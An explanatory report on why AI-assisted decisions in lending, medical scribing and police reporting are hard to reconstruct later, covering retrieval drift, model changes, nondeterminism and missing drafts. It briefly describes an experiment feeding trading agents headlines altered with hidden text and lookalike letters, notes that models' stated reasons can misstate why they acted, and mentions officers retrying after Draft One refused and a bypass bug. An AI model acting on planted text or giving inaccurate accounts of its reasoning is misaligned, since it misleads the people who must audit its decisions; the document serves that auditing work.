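To rank passages by meaning, the software uses an *embedding model* to turn each passage into a list of numbers, which the index stores. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way and scores each passage for similarity to it. If every list is scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, a common score is found by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results. With lists of two numbers (real ones contain hundreds),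 a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.6. Scoring every passage in a large collection is slow, so many systems use an approximate index that checks only the most likely candidates.

Suppose that, in the history where the underwriter overrode an approval, the underwriter had first asked an AI assistant, "Is two years in the job enough for a €20,000 loan?" The assistant retrieves the three best-matching passages from the lender's manuals. In June the lender adds a manual for car loans and rebuilds the index.

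| Passage | Score | Rank in March | Rank in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years in the same job normally shows stable employment | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Two years in the job is enough for a car loan | 0.85 | Not yet added | 2 |
| Count years in the job from the date on the contract | 0.83 | 2 | 3 |
| For loans above €15,000, require three years in the job | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |

In March the model received the rule about loans above €15,000 and answered "No". The log contains only the question and this answer. When a reviewer asks the same question in September, the rule is still in the manual but ranks fourth in the search results, and the model receives only the top three passages. None of them contains a reason to refuse, so the model answers "Yes". With only the log to go on, the reviewer is likely to conclude that the model made up its earlier answer.

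Wang and Tallent (2025) measured this effect in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. They indexed about 7,920 documents, asked 100 questions and saved the top 50 results for each. After they added about 1,980 more documents, about 80% of the original results remained in the top 50 on average. With one type of index, the share ranged from 64% to 92% depending on the question. The added documents displaced some results but left the rest in the same order, as in the table. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. Any two of the three models they tested agreed on only about half of the top 50.

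Rebuilding an index from the same documents can change search results, depending on the software. Wang and Tallent got identical results every time with FAISS, a widely used search library, but they had fixed the random settings that affect how it builds an index. When Suzuki rebuilt the default vector index in Elasticsearch, another search program, 3 of 33 questions returned different results. Elasticsearch's keyword ranking also changed after Suzuki added and then deleted a document, because the program keeps deleted documents in its files for a while. A reviewer could therefore confirm that an index lists the same documents as before and still get a different ranking. Suzuki avoided the problem by scoring every passage belonging to the device in question, which gave the same results in every rerun on the same type of processor.

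The safest approach is to save the retrieved passages themselves, in order, with the version of each source document. If a log contains only an index version number, the lender must also keep every old index and its embedding model.

### Web pages and documents edited in place

An assistant may also read live web pages. Suppose it finds a notice on the website of the applicant's employer that a factory will close, and the company takes the notice down a week later. The link in the log then opens a page without it. A web archive might have a copy from another day, but this would not prove what was on the page when the assistant read it. Some websites also show different content to different visitors, so even a copy someone else made at the same moment could differ.

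A screenshot isn't always enough to show what a model received. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which researchers altered, on a single day, the news headlines that trading systems read. They used hidden text and letters that look like ordinary ones but have different computer codes. The systems' annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points. A headline with lookalike letters would seem normal to a person, so a reviewer would need the exact characters that the model received.

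Internal documents can also change without notice. A credit policy may keep the same file name and link through dozens of edits. Version history helps, but the officer must also know when the software last copied the policy into the search index before the decision. If the lender edited a rule on 5 March but the software did not update the index until 15 March, a decision on 12 March used the old rule. An officer who opened the version in force that day would read the new rule, which the model had not received.

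### Medical visits without a recording

Doctors now often use an *AI scribe*, which records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a medical note. An Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper sometimes added text nobody had spoken. In one recording it invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". One team of computer scientists found 187 such inventions in more than 13,000 clear audio clips, a little over 1%. Other researchers and developers reported far higher rates, up to nearly every transcript.

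Over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe that the company Nabla built on Whisper. The tool erased the audio for what Nabla called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with the original recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla replied that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes.

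A clinician who has just seen the patient may well notice an invented drug in the note. Months later, a reviewer with only the final note can't tell whether the patient mentioned the drug, the transcription software invented it or the clinician added it. A transcript can show whether the error arose before or after transcription. But it may attribute words to the wrong speaker, and the resulting note may still read naturally. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, warns that such mix-ups can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own.

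The audio would show what people said, but it can't be used to recreate a lost transcript or draft exactly. Futurism's *Generative AI and medical documents. What could go wrong?* reports that the researcher Allison Koenecke found that Whisper made up different text when it was run again on the same file. Healthcare Dive reports that an AI scribe would produce a different note each time from the same visit. A full reconstruction therefore needs the audio, the transcript, the draft and the final note. Police reports drafted from body-camera audio present the same problem.

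By 2026 many providers kept recordings for days or weeks:

- Nabla still did not store audio by default, according to Nabla's *HIPAA*, an undated help page, and kept other medical data for 14 days unless the customer changed the period.
- Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system that uses the scribe Abridge, told reporters that it stored recordings for no more than 14 days, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026).
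- UCLA Health kept audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot for up to 90, according to Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times story.
- UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days.
- Athelas, another vendor, keeps audio and transcripts unless the customer sets a time limit.

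These periods give a clinician time to check a note but may end long before a patient complains. Such early deletion is partly intentional. As IPCSG recounts, Goodman and Morgan believe that most or perhaps all US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice suits. Institutions rarely publish their policies, so the two relied on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks. Privacy is another reason to delete. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance for England last updated by March 2026, allows staff to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

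*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a clinic keeps the audio under restricted access until the clinician has checked the transcript, or for a short fixed period so that staff can check a sample. The clinic then deletes the audio and keeps transcripts without patients' names for quality reviews. This would be a clear improvement on immediate deletion, because sampling can reveal how often a tool makes mistakes. But once the audio is deleted, staff can't use it to check whether the tool made a mistake in a particular patient's visit. A clinic could reduce this problem by suspending deletion as soon as anyone questions a note, much as NHS England tells organisations to do when a patient requests their data.

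### Keeping the file, a hash or a link

For each document, the lender can store the file itself, a content hash or a link. A payslip image might take up half a megabyte and a link 100 bytes. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method takes up 32 bytes.

| | What it can prove later | Storage for a million payslips | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | What the document showed | 500 gigabytes | Someone replaces it, or privacy rules require its deletion |
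| Hash | Whether a file that someone produces is identical | 32 megabytes | Nobody has an identical copy |
| Link | Where the document was | 100 megabytes | Someone edits, moves or deletes the document |

As with copied database values, storage is a small part of the cost of keeping files, because the lender also has to protect and eventually delete them.

A hash can make someone else's copy of a payslip useful as evidence, although it can't recreate the payslip. If the applicant still has the uploaded photograph and its hash matches the one on record, the lender received exactly that image, with €2,860 on it. The hashes match only if the files are identical. If a messaging app has compressed the photograph, its hash will be different even though every figure on the payslip is still legible, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the applicant has produced a different payslip.

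Hashes work better for text that the lender already keeps elsewhere. Nakrani's AuditWeave can record a hash of each retrieved passage. If the lender has every old version of its manuals and the code that split them, a reviewer can split them again, hash every passage and look for matches. In the €20,000 loan example, this would recover the rule that had dropped to fourth place. But if the code has changed and starts each passage even one word later, none of the hashes will match.

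Hashes can also show where a rerun departs from the original. Suzuki recorded a hash at every stage, then repeated the whole process on a different type of processor. Comparing the hashes showed that the recognised text had changed for 10 of 43 scanned documents and the retrieved passages for 126 of 776 questions. Hashes do not prove that the original record was accurate. Nakrani's design relies on the software having recorded the right file, and linking the hashes into a chain can reveal only later tampering.

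The lender should keep the payslip image and the text recognised from it, because the applicant may not have another copy. It can store each version of a manual once and refer to it by hash from thousands of decisions, as Suzuki's system does with passages. For a web page, it should save the text that the model received, with the address and the time, because the website's owner has no duty to keep the old version.

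## Model outputs and the settings behind them

Once the right payslip is on file, the complaints officer still has to find out what the lender's software did with it. The formula produced a score, a program compared the score with a cut-off, and an underwriter saw the result. Each step used the output of the one before, so if the lender didn't save an output, anyone reviewing the next step is missing an input.

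### Scores, cut-offs and discarded attempts

Suppose the lender saved the score, and the officer finds 566 in the file. Two of the three histories remain possible: the higher cut-off of 570 and the underwriter's override. If the lender overwrites the cut-off in its settings file whenever the policy changes, the officer will find only today's 560. It will look as if the system approved the loan, and the officer may question an underwriter who did not intervene. Saving 570 next to the score would have prevented this.

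Many systems keep only a label such as "low risk" or "high risk". An applicant who missed the cut-off by one point gets the same label as one who missed it by 130. If the lender later decides that a cut-off of 570 was too strict, it can't identify the people who scored between 560 and 570 without recalculating every score from the input values used at the time. The label also changes meaning when the cut-off changes, so a score of 566 is "high risk" with a cut-off of 570 but "low risk" with a cut-off of 560.

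Ranked lists lose information in a similar way. Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top ten. If the software saves only those ten names and another applicant complains, nobody can tell from the record whether that applicant came eleventh, came last, or was never ranked because the software failed to open the CV.

A language model may produce several answers before one is recorded. Suppose an assistant recommends approval in 20% of its attempts at a borderline application, and an employee can press a button to get a new answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A file with only the last answer doesn't show whether the assistant recommended approval at once or after four refusals. Software can cause the same distortion unintentionally, because many programs discard an answer that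 is cut short or in the wrong format and try again. If refusals tend to be longer and hit the length limit more often, retrying will raise the share of approvals among the recorded answers.

### The settings behind a language model's answer

A language model has billions of weights where the lender's formula has two, and its answer also depends on settings that several organisations control.

The model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each position it calculates a number z for every possible token, and software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the probability of token i as:

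P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the next token must be either "approve", with z = 2, or "decline", with z = 1. The model writes "approve" with a probability of 88% at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of 0, the software skips the random choice and takes the token with the highest z.

| Setting | What it affects | What the lender can usually see |
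|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model answers | A name, which may not identify one version |
| System prompt | The standing instructions before the user's question | Its own instructions, but not always the provider's |
| Sampling settings | How random the choice of tokens is | The values it sets itself |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through before answering | The level it requests, or a product's default |
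| Filters | Whether software blocks or changes a question or answer | Often only the result |
| Tool permissions | Whether the model can search the web or query a database | What it has allowed, and the calls if it logs them |

The provider can see most of this, while the underwriter normally sees only the answer and the applicant may not see even that. Even an honest provider may add settings its customers don't know about. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes undocumented settings such as temperature scaling, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

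Such settings can noticeably affect the quality of a model's output. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints about its coding assistant in March and April 2026 to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed the change. From 26 March to 10 April, a fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. It removed the line on 20 April, after one of its tests showed that the line reduced performance by 3%.

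The model names stayed the same, so a log that recorded only "Opus 4.6" would not distinguish these periods. All three changes were in the products built around the models, so customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A lender that buys a finished assistant therefore has more settings to ask its supplier about than one that sends its own prompts to a model.

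Even settings that an organisation controls may be hard to find later. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version, prompt templates and sampling settings that were active at the time. In many organisations these are scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. The paper proposes a single log that records each change to a setting and, in a separate entry, who approved it. Linked hashes would reveal later tampering. The lender could log changes to its cut-off in the same way and put the number of the current settings entry in each decision record.

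### Models that change behind a fixed name

Most organisations use large language models through a provider's servers and choose a model by name. Providers intend some names to refer to different models over time. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports that Google gives notice and then switches its "latest" names to each new release, and that it recommends a specific stable version for most products. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is supposed to keep referring to one version.

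Even a dated model name doesn't identify the exact configuration behind an answer. For some of its models, OpenAI returned a code called a system fingerprint with each answer, to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six model names in groups of 100 requests, using the same account and settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Four of the names were dated, but no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the answers from any of them.

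OpenAI does not publicly explain what each fingerprint means. A new one could reflect different hardware or serving software with no noticeable effect on answers, so these counts don't show that the model itself changed. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the answers instead. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. A change to a model can show up in these probabilities long before it alters the wording. In tests on models that the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training. On the live services, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes were in models whose weights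 anyone can download. When asked about the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and two other providers did not reply.

Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is consistent with the many fingerprints in the other study if most of OpenAI's adjustments barely affect the probabilities. But the two studies covered different months, and the researchers deliberately ignored small shifts in the probabilities.

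The method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the lender could easily run it and keep a list of dates on which its model probably changed. It works only where the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that could be reached did so.

With automatic routing, the model can differ from one request to the next. Schmalbach describes a router from Amazon that predicts how well several models would answer a prompt and chooses one by quality and cost. A lender using it could get answers from different models for two similar applicants on the same afternoon. OpenRouter can also send a request to a substitute when the first model is overloaded or its content rules block the request. Both services return the name of the model that answered, but a later reviewer can use it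 only if the lender saves it.

Providers eventually retire old models, which makes replay impossible. If the lender's model has been retired by September, the officer can no longer send it the March prompt, even if the full prompt is on file. Sending the prompt to a newer model shows only how that model responds. A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep the weights for as long as it likes, but with a hosted model, the stored answer may be the only surviving evidence of what the model recommended.

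### Route receipts

In May 2026 Schmalbach proposed that providers attach a *route receipt* to each answer, a short record of how their systems handled the request. The proposed format has these fields:

| Field | Required | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | Yes | The version of the receipt format |
| receipt_id, request_id | Yes | Codes for the receipt and the request |
| served_at | Yes | The date and time |
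| model_identifier_type | Yes | Whether the name refers to a fixed version, a moving alias or a router |
| fallback | Yes | Whether a substitute took over, and optionally which one and why |
| safety | Yes | Whether a safety measure intervened, and optionally whether it blocked, masked, rewrote or refused something |
| region_class | Yes | The kind of processing location, such as a region the user chose or a global service |
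| completion_status | Yes | Whether the answer is complete or stopped early, for example at a length limit |
| redactions | Yes | Which fields the provider has hidden and why, and optionally who may see them |
| requested_model, resolved_model | No | The name the customer asked for and the version that answered |
| service_tier | No | The class of service requested and the one used |
| effort | No | The reasoning effort requested and whether the model ran out of budget |
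| tools | No | Which tools the model used, how often, and references to the results |
| context | No | Whether software cut the input short, and how many items it retrieved |
| provider_chain | No | The companies and models that handled the request |
| retention_class | No | The retention category, from short-lived to held for an audit |
| provider_extensions | No | Anything else the provider wants to add |

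The format distinguishes facts that a provider withheld, marked "trade secret" for example, from facts that it never recorded, marked "not collected". Similarly, a fallback status of "none" means that no substitute took over, while "unknown" means that one may have.

The receipt's fields for the model's name are optional, so a provider could issue a valid receipt without identifying the model that answered. The format has no standard place for the system prompt or the temperature, which would have to go under provider_extensions. Providers also fill in the receipts themselves. Schmalbach excludes hidden reasoning and the router's internal rules because he expects providers to reject anything that exposes them.

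The proposal is still untested. Schmalbach compared six commercial platforms and two open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, using public documentation as of 29 April 2026. Several reported parts of a receipt, such as the class of service or the substitute model, but none provided a complete receipt with each answer. The lender can therefore save the parts its provider returns, but has to record its own system prompt and settings separately.

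### Why identical requests can get different answers

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, so the same model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change between runs.

Suppose a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it rounds the total of 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

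The order of these additions depends partly on other customers' requests. A server processes several requests together in a *batch*, and its software may divide up the sums differently for large and small batches. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. Usually this doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can determine which one ranks first. The rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

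Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies batching as the main cause of nondeterminism. The AI company points out that if a server processes exactly the same batch twice, it gets exactly the same numbers, because the calculations a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on the order in which a graphics chip finishes its parallel work. Many engineers had blamed that order, which can be unpredictable.

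To measure the effect, the company gave a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

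Both continuations are true, and much of this variation may be harmless. But if a model assigns nearly equal probabilities to "approve" and "decline", the applicant's result could depend on how many other people were using the server at the time. A test of one prompt on one model can't show how often that would happen.

The company then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a much smaller model, 1,000 shorter answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

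Making results repeatable may reduce the output of a busy provider's servers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request that needed repeatable results forced the whole batch through slower calculations and reduced the server's output by 56%. Newer methods reduce output less. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of batches instead of rewriting every calculation. It produced between 15% and 324% more output than the batch-independent approach while keeping answers identical.

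By late 2026, both vLLM and SGLang offered repeatable answers as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version, limited to certain chips and tested on a list of models. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* says the SGLang version also works at temperatures above 0 if the user sets a *seed*, the number the software uses to generate its random choices. A lender that records the seed can then reproduce an answer even if it involved random choices. The option is off by default in both programs, and only whoever runs the server can turn it on, so a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do so.

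Servers often save the work done on the start of a prompt and reuse it for later requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change an answer even without batching, when the server handles one request at a time. A different chip or software version can also change the numbers a model computes, and Thinking Machines Lab does not claim that its fix prevents this. An exact replay would need the same prompt, settings, seed, hardware and software.

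An officer who reruns a prompt from March on an ordinary server should therefore repeat it, perhaps 100 times. If the March answer appears in a third of the runs, ordinary variation may explain why a single rerun gave a different answer. If it never appears, something else has probably changed.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, some answers from Anthropic's Claude models were worse than they should have been. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes this to three faults in the servers and software that ran the models.

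On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got far more bad answers than others. The share also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

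The other two faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token. This last fault depended partly on batch size, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Suppose a lender had used Sonnet 4 for 1,000 decisions in mid-August. At the average rate, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, though the true number could have been zero or much higher because of the repeated misrouting. The lender's files would contain the correct model name and prompt for all 1,000 decisions, but nothing to identify the affected ones. A route receipt might not have helped, because Schmalbach's format has no field for the group of servers.

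Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. The early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company's standard tests missed the problem. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work. They limit when engineers can look at customers' conversations, especially ones users haven't reported, so the engineers often couldn't examine the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the errors.

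These rules protect people whose conversations contain private matters, and loosening them would weaken that protection. The lender can reduce its dependence on the provider by keeping its own copies of prompts and answers. It could then search its files for stray Thai characters without any Anthropic engineer reading a customer's data. The dropped tokens would be harder to find, because an answer with a slightly worse word can look normal.

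### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

In March, the underwriter asked the AI assistant whether two years in the job was enough for a €20,000 loan, and it answered "No". If the lender hasn't kept the records, the officer can't recover the reasoning by asking the assistant, because a model can consult its earlier reasoning only if that text is in its prompt. When the Claude Code fault deleted earlier reasoning from a session, the model carried on without it, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

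In September the assistant would receive the officer's question, perhaps its own March answer, and whatever passages the search now finds. Those passages no longer include the rule requiring three years in the job for loans above €15,000. The assistant might reply that the applicant's debts were too high, which sounds sensible but had nothing to do with the March answer.

Reasoning that the model wrote when it made the decision is better evidence than an explanation written months later, but it can still be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, published in November 2026, cites research showing that the reasons trading agents give can misstate why they acted or which inputs mattered. It ranks an agent's own reasoning and stated confidence as the weakest of five kinds of evidence, equivalent to what a company's managers tell their auditors. Yet of the ten kinds of information the survey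 looks for, studies most often record the agent's reasoning and confidence. They least often record whether the agent makes the same decision again on identical inputs.

Rerunning the model with one input removed is a more direct test of what influenced its answer. The survey describes an invented agent that buys shares after reading an altered headline, and suggests that a reviewer rerun the decision with and without the headline. The officer could do the same with the three-year rule. If the assistant answers "No" in 96 of 100 runs with the rule in the prompt and in 5 of 100 without it, the rule was very probably decisive in March, whatever reason the assistant gave. This test requires the exact prompt, the settings and the March version of the model, so the officer can't run it once the provider has retired that version.

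## Human overrides, edits and approvals

Even if the exact prompt and the March version of the model had survived, the complaints officer would know only what the lender's systems recommended. The underwriter made the final decision. In the third possible history of the declined loan, the system recommended approval but the underwriter declined the application. This is an *override*, a human action that replaces or sets aside an AI system's recommendation.

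### Four responses to a recommendation

Suppose the system recommends approving a loan of €20,000. The underwriter can respond in at least four ways:

| Response | What the underwriter does | Outcome | What a typical file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Confirms the recommendation | €20,000 approved | The outcome |
| Reject | Sets the recommendation aside | Declined | The outcome, often with a reason |
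| Edit | Approves a smaller loan | €12,000 approved | The new amount, which may have replaced the old one |
| Change an input | Changes the years in the job from two to one and runs the score again | Declined | A recommendation to decline, which the underwriter accepted |

Rejections of AI recommendations tend to leave the clearest record, because the software may ask for a reason or send the file to a supervisor. After an acceptance, the case moves on, and often the only evidence is the outcome. An underwriter who accepts a recommendation may have checked the payslip and agreed, glanced at the score, or approved fifty applications with one click, and the file would look the same in all three cases. A reviewer investigating a bad recommendation would want to know whether anyone had a real chance to catch it.

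An input change can be even more misleading, because it makes a disagreement look like agreement. If the underwriter changes the applicant's time in the job from two years to one, the score falls from 566 to 558, below the cut-off of 560, and the system recommends declining the loan. The underwriter may have a good reason, such as a contract showing that the applicant started only 14 months ago, or may want to decline the loan without explaining an override. A reviewer can investigate only if the lender kept both runs, the name of the person who changed the figure, and the document that supported the change.

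### Confirming or excluding an override

To confirm that the underwriter overrode the system, the officer needs the recommendation, the final choice, and something that ties both to the same application. Three entries would be enough:

| Time on 12 March | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14:52 | Score 566, cut-off 560, "approve" shown on screen | Scoring program |
| 14:58 | Recommendation rejected: "under three years in job, loan above €15,000" | Underwriter 17 |
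| 15:00 | Application declined | Underwriter 17 |

Ruling out an override is harder, because the absence of an entry is evidence only if the log is complete. The lender can deal with this by recording a human action for every decision, including acceptances. An entry that reads "decline shown, accepted by underwriter 17" would rule out an override, and the officer could go back to the income figure and the cut-off. The lender can also check for gaps by comparing counts. If it made 1,000 decisions in a week and has 997 entries for human actions, three are missing.

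The first entry should record what appeared on the screen, which can differ from what the program calculated. A page that hasn't refreshed may still show yesterday's score. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the scores that Allegheny County's hotline staff saw, and they found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. If the researchers had only had the recalculated scores, some of those sound judgments would have looked like staff ignoring the tool.

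### Police reports drafted by Draft One

Edits are the hardest of the four responses to reconstruct when the AI output is a page of text. Axon's Draft One, for example, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft of a police report's narrative, with bracketed gaps for facts it couldn't find in the audio. The officer corrects the draft, fills the gaps, signs a statement that the report is accurate, and submits it or pastes it into the department's records system.

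In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version. The draft was gone once an officer pasted the text into another system and closed the window. If the officer had generated several drafts from the same audio, nobody could compare them.

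EFF gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that they are listening. The software might treat this as agreement or even a confession. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Lee agreed that he had taken the bicycle", and Lee denies agreeing to anything.

| In the AI draft? | In the final report? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The software wrote the sentence and the officer left it in |
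| No | Yes | The officer added it |
| Yes | No | The software wrote it and the officer took it out |

With only the final report, a court can't tell whether the officer misstated the conversation or overlooked the software's mistake. The recording may show that Lee never agreed, but not which of these happened. EFF points out that an officer accused of lying could blame the AI, and an officer who did overlook an AI error would have trouble proving it.

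The audit log didn't settle this. According to EFF, it recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the statement, and when anyone changed the tool's settings. EFF concluded from the manuals that a department could not export a list of all the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce one. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because each one carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon itself tracked which reports used the tool, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

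Axon was open about discarding drafts. At a round table, its product manager for generative AI said this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. He added that customers wouldn't have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either.

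Axon also relies on the officer's review. On its product page, it presents the event log as a way to support transparency "without storing the draft itself", and notes that officers already dictate reports over the phone and sign them afterwards. It also describes a study in which 24 experts rated reports written with Draft One as equal to ordinary ones in comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and better in terminology and coherence. In a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Axon said its safeguards make the tool's use "visible at every stage".

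These safeguards can show that an officer used the tool and took responsibility for the result, which matters legally, but not who wrote a disputed sentence. The word-processor comparison fails because an officer using a word processor writes both the earlier drafts and the final report. A signature is also weaker evidence of review than it appears. EFF reports that Axon told the Colorado department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

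Comparing drafts with final reports was not technically difficult either. Axon's *FAQ* (June 2025) describes a project in which a language model compares the two, removes personal details and summarises the changes so that Axon can improve the product. Axon may keep the summaries for up to seven years. Under Axon's terms (2021), customers are in the underlying programme by default and can opt out by email. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a later project in which software learns each agency's preferred style from pairs of drafts and reports and deletes its working copies within six hours. Summaries without names or case numbers would show Axon's engineers what officers often correct, but a court could not use them to trace the sentence about Lee.

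### California's law and Axon's retention setting

California changed the rules with SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025. Since 1 January 2026, section 13663 of the California Penal Code has required police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. It defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Agencies must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. The report itself must name the AI program, disclose its use and carry the officer's signature.

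The law partly addresses Axon's worry about disclosure by providing that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer who finds an error in the draft can't simply present it as something the officer once claimed. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it, according to an analysis of *SB 524* (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the opponents objected to the administrative burden, though the head of the officers' association thought amendments had improved the bill. Police in Fresno expected to make only a minor change, because their system already produced disclosures and audit trails.

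Keeping first drafts was a bigger change. When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that departments would have to get Axon to change Draft One, save the first drafts on their own, or stop using the tool.

Axon did change the product to support such laws. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised on 18 May, describes a retention feature planned for release in December 2025. The feature is available only in the United States and is off by default. Axon says it doesn't want to store drafts automatically before an agency has updated its policies. A California agency therefore has to turn the feature on or find another way to keep the drafts.

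When the setting is on, Axon saves the AI draft before the officer inserts it into the report and begins editing. Administrators can download this draft as a text file. They can then check whether it contained the sentence about Lee, but they can't trace the officer's later changes because Axon doesn't save the edited versions. The guide doesn't specify what happens to drafts that the officer discarded, or had the software shorten, before inserting one.

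The saved draft also doesn't show which details came from the officer. Before the software writes the draft, the officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store these details, and the log shows only whether the officer supplied any. If the draft contains "Lee agreed that he had taken the bicycle" but Lee doesn't agree to this in the recording, the software may have invented the statement or the officer may have supplied it. California's definition describes such a draft as the work of AI alone, even though some of its content may come from the officer.

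A second, optional setting deletes drafts made in Axon's evidence system once all the recordings behind them have been deleted. With it on, an agency that keeps footage for two years and reports for ten would lose its drafts eight years earlier than California law allows. Axon warns agencies that keep reports longer than evidence not to use this setting.

The log is more useful for spotting inputs that an officer changed after a refusal. By default, Draft One refuses to write reports about felonies or arrests. Each logged request includes the incident type, the charge level and whether there was an arrest, so a supervisor can see if an officer changed one of these and tried again. Axon's 2026 guide also describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's users.

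An officer can still use part of the text without signing for it, because the evidence system allows copying 250 characters at a time, up to half the draft, before it requires a signature. A log with a request but no signature therefore doesn't prove that the officer abandoned the draft.

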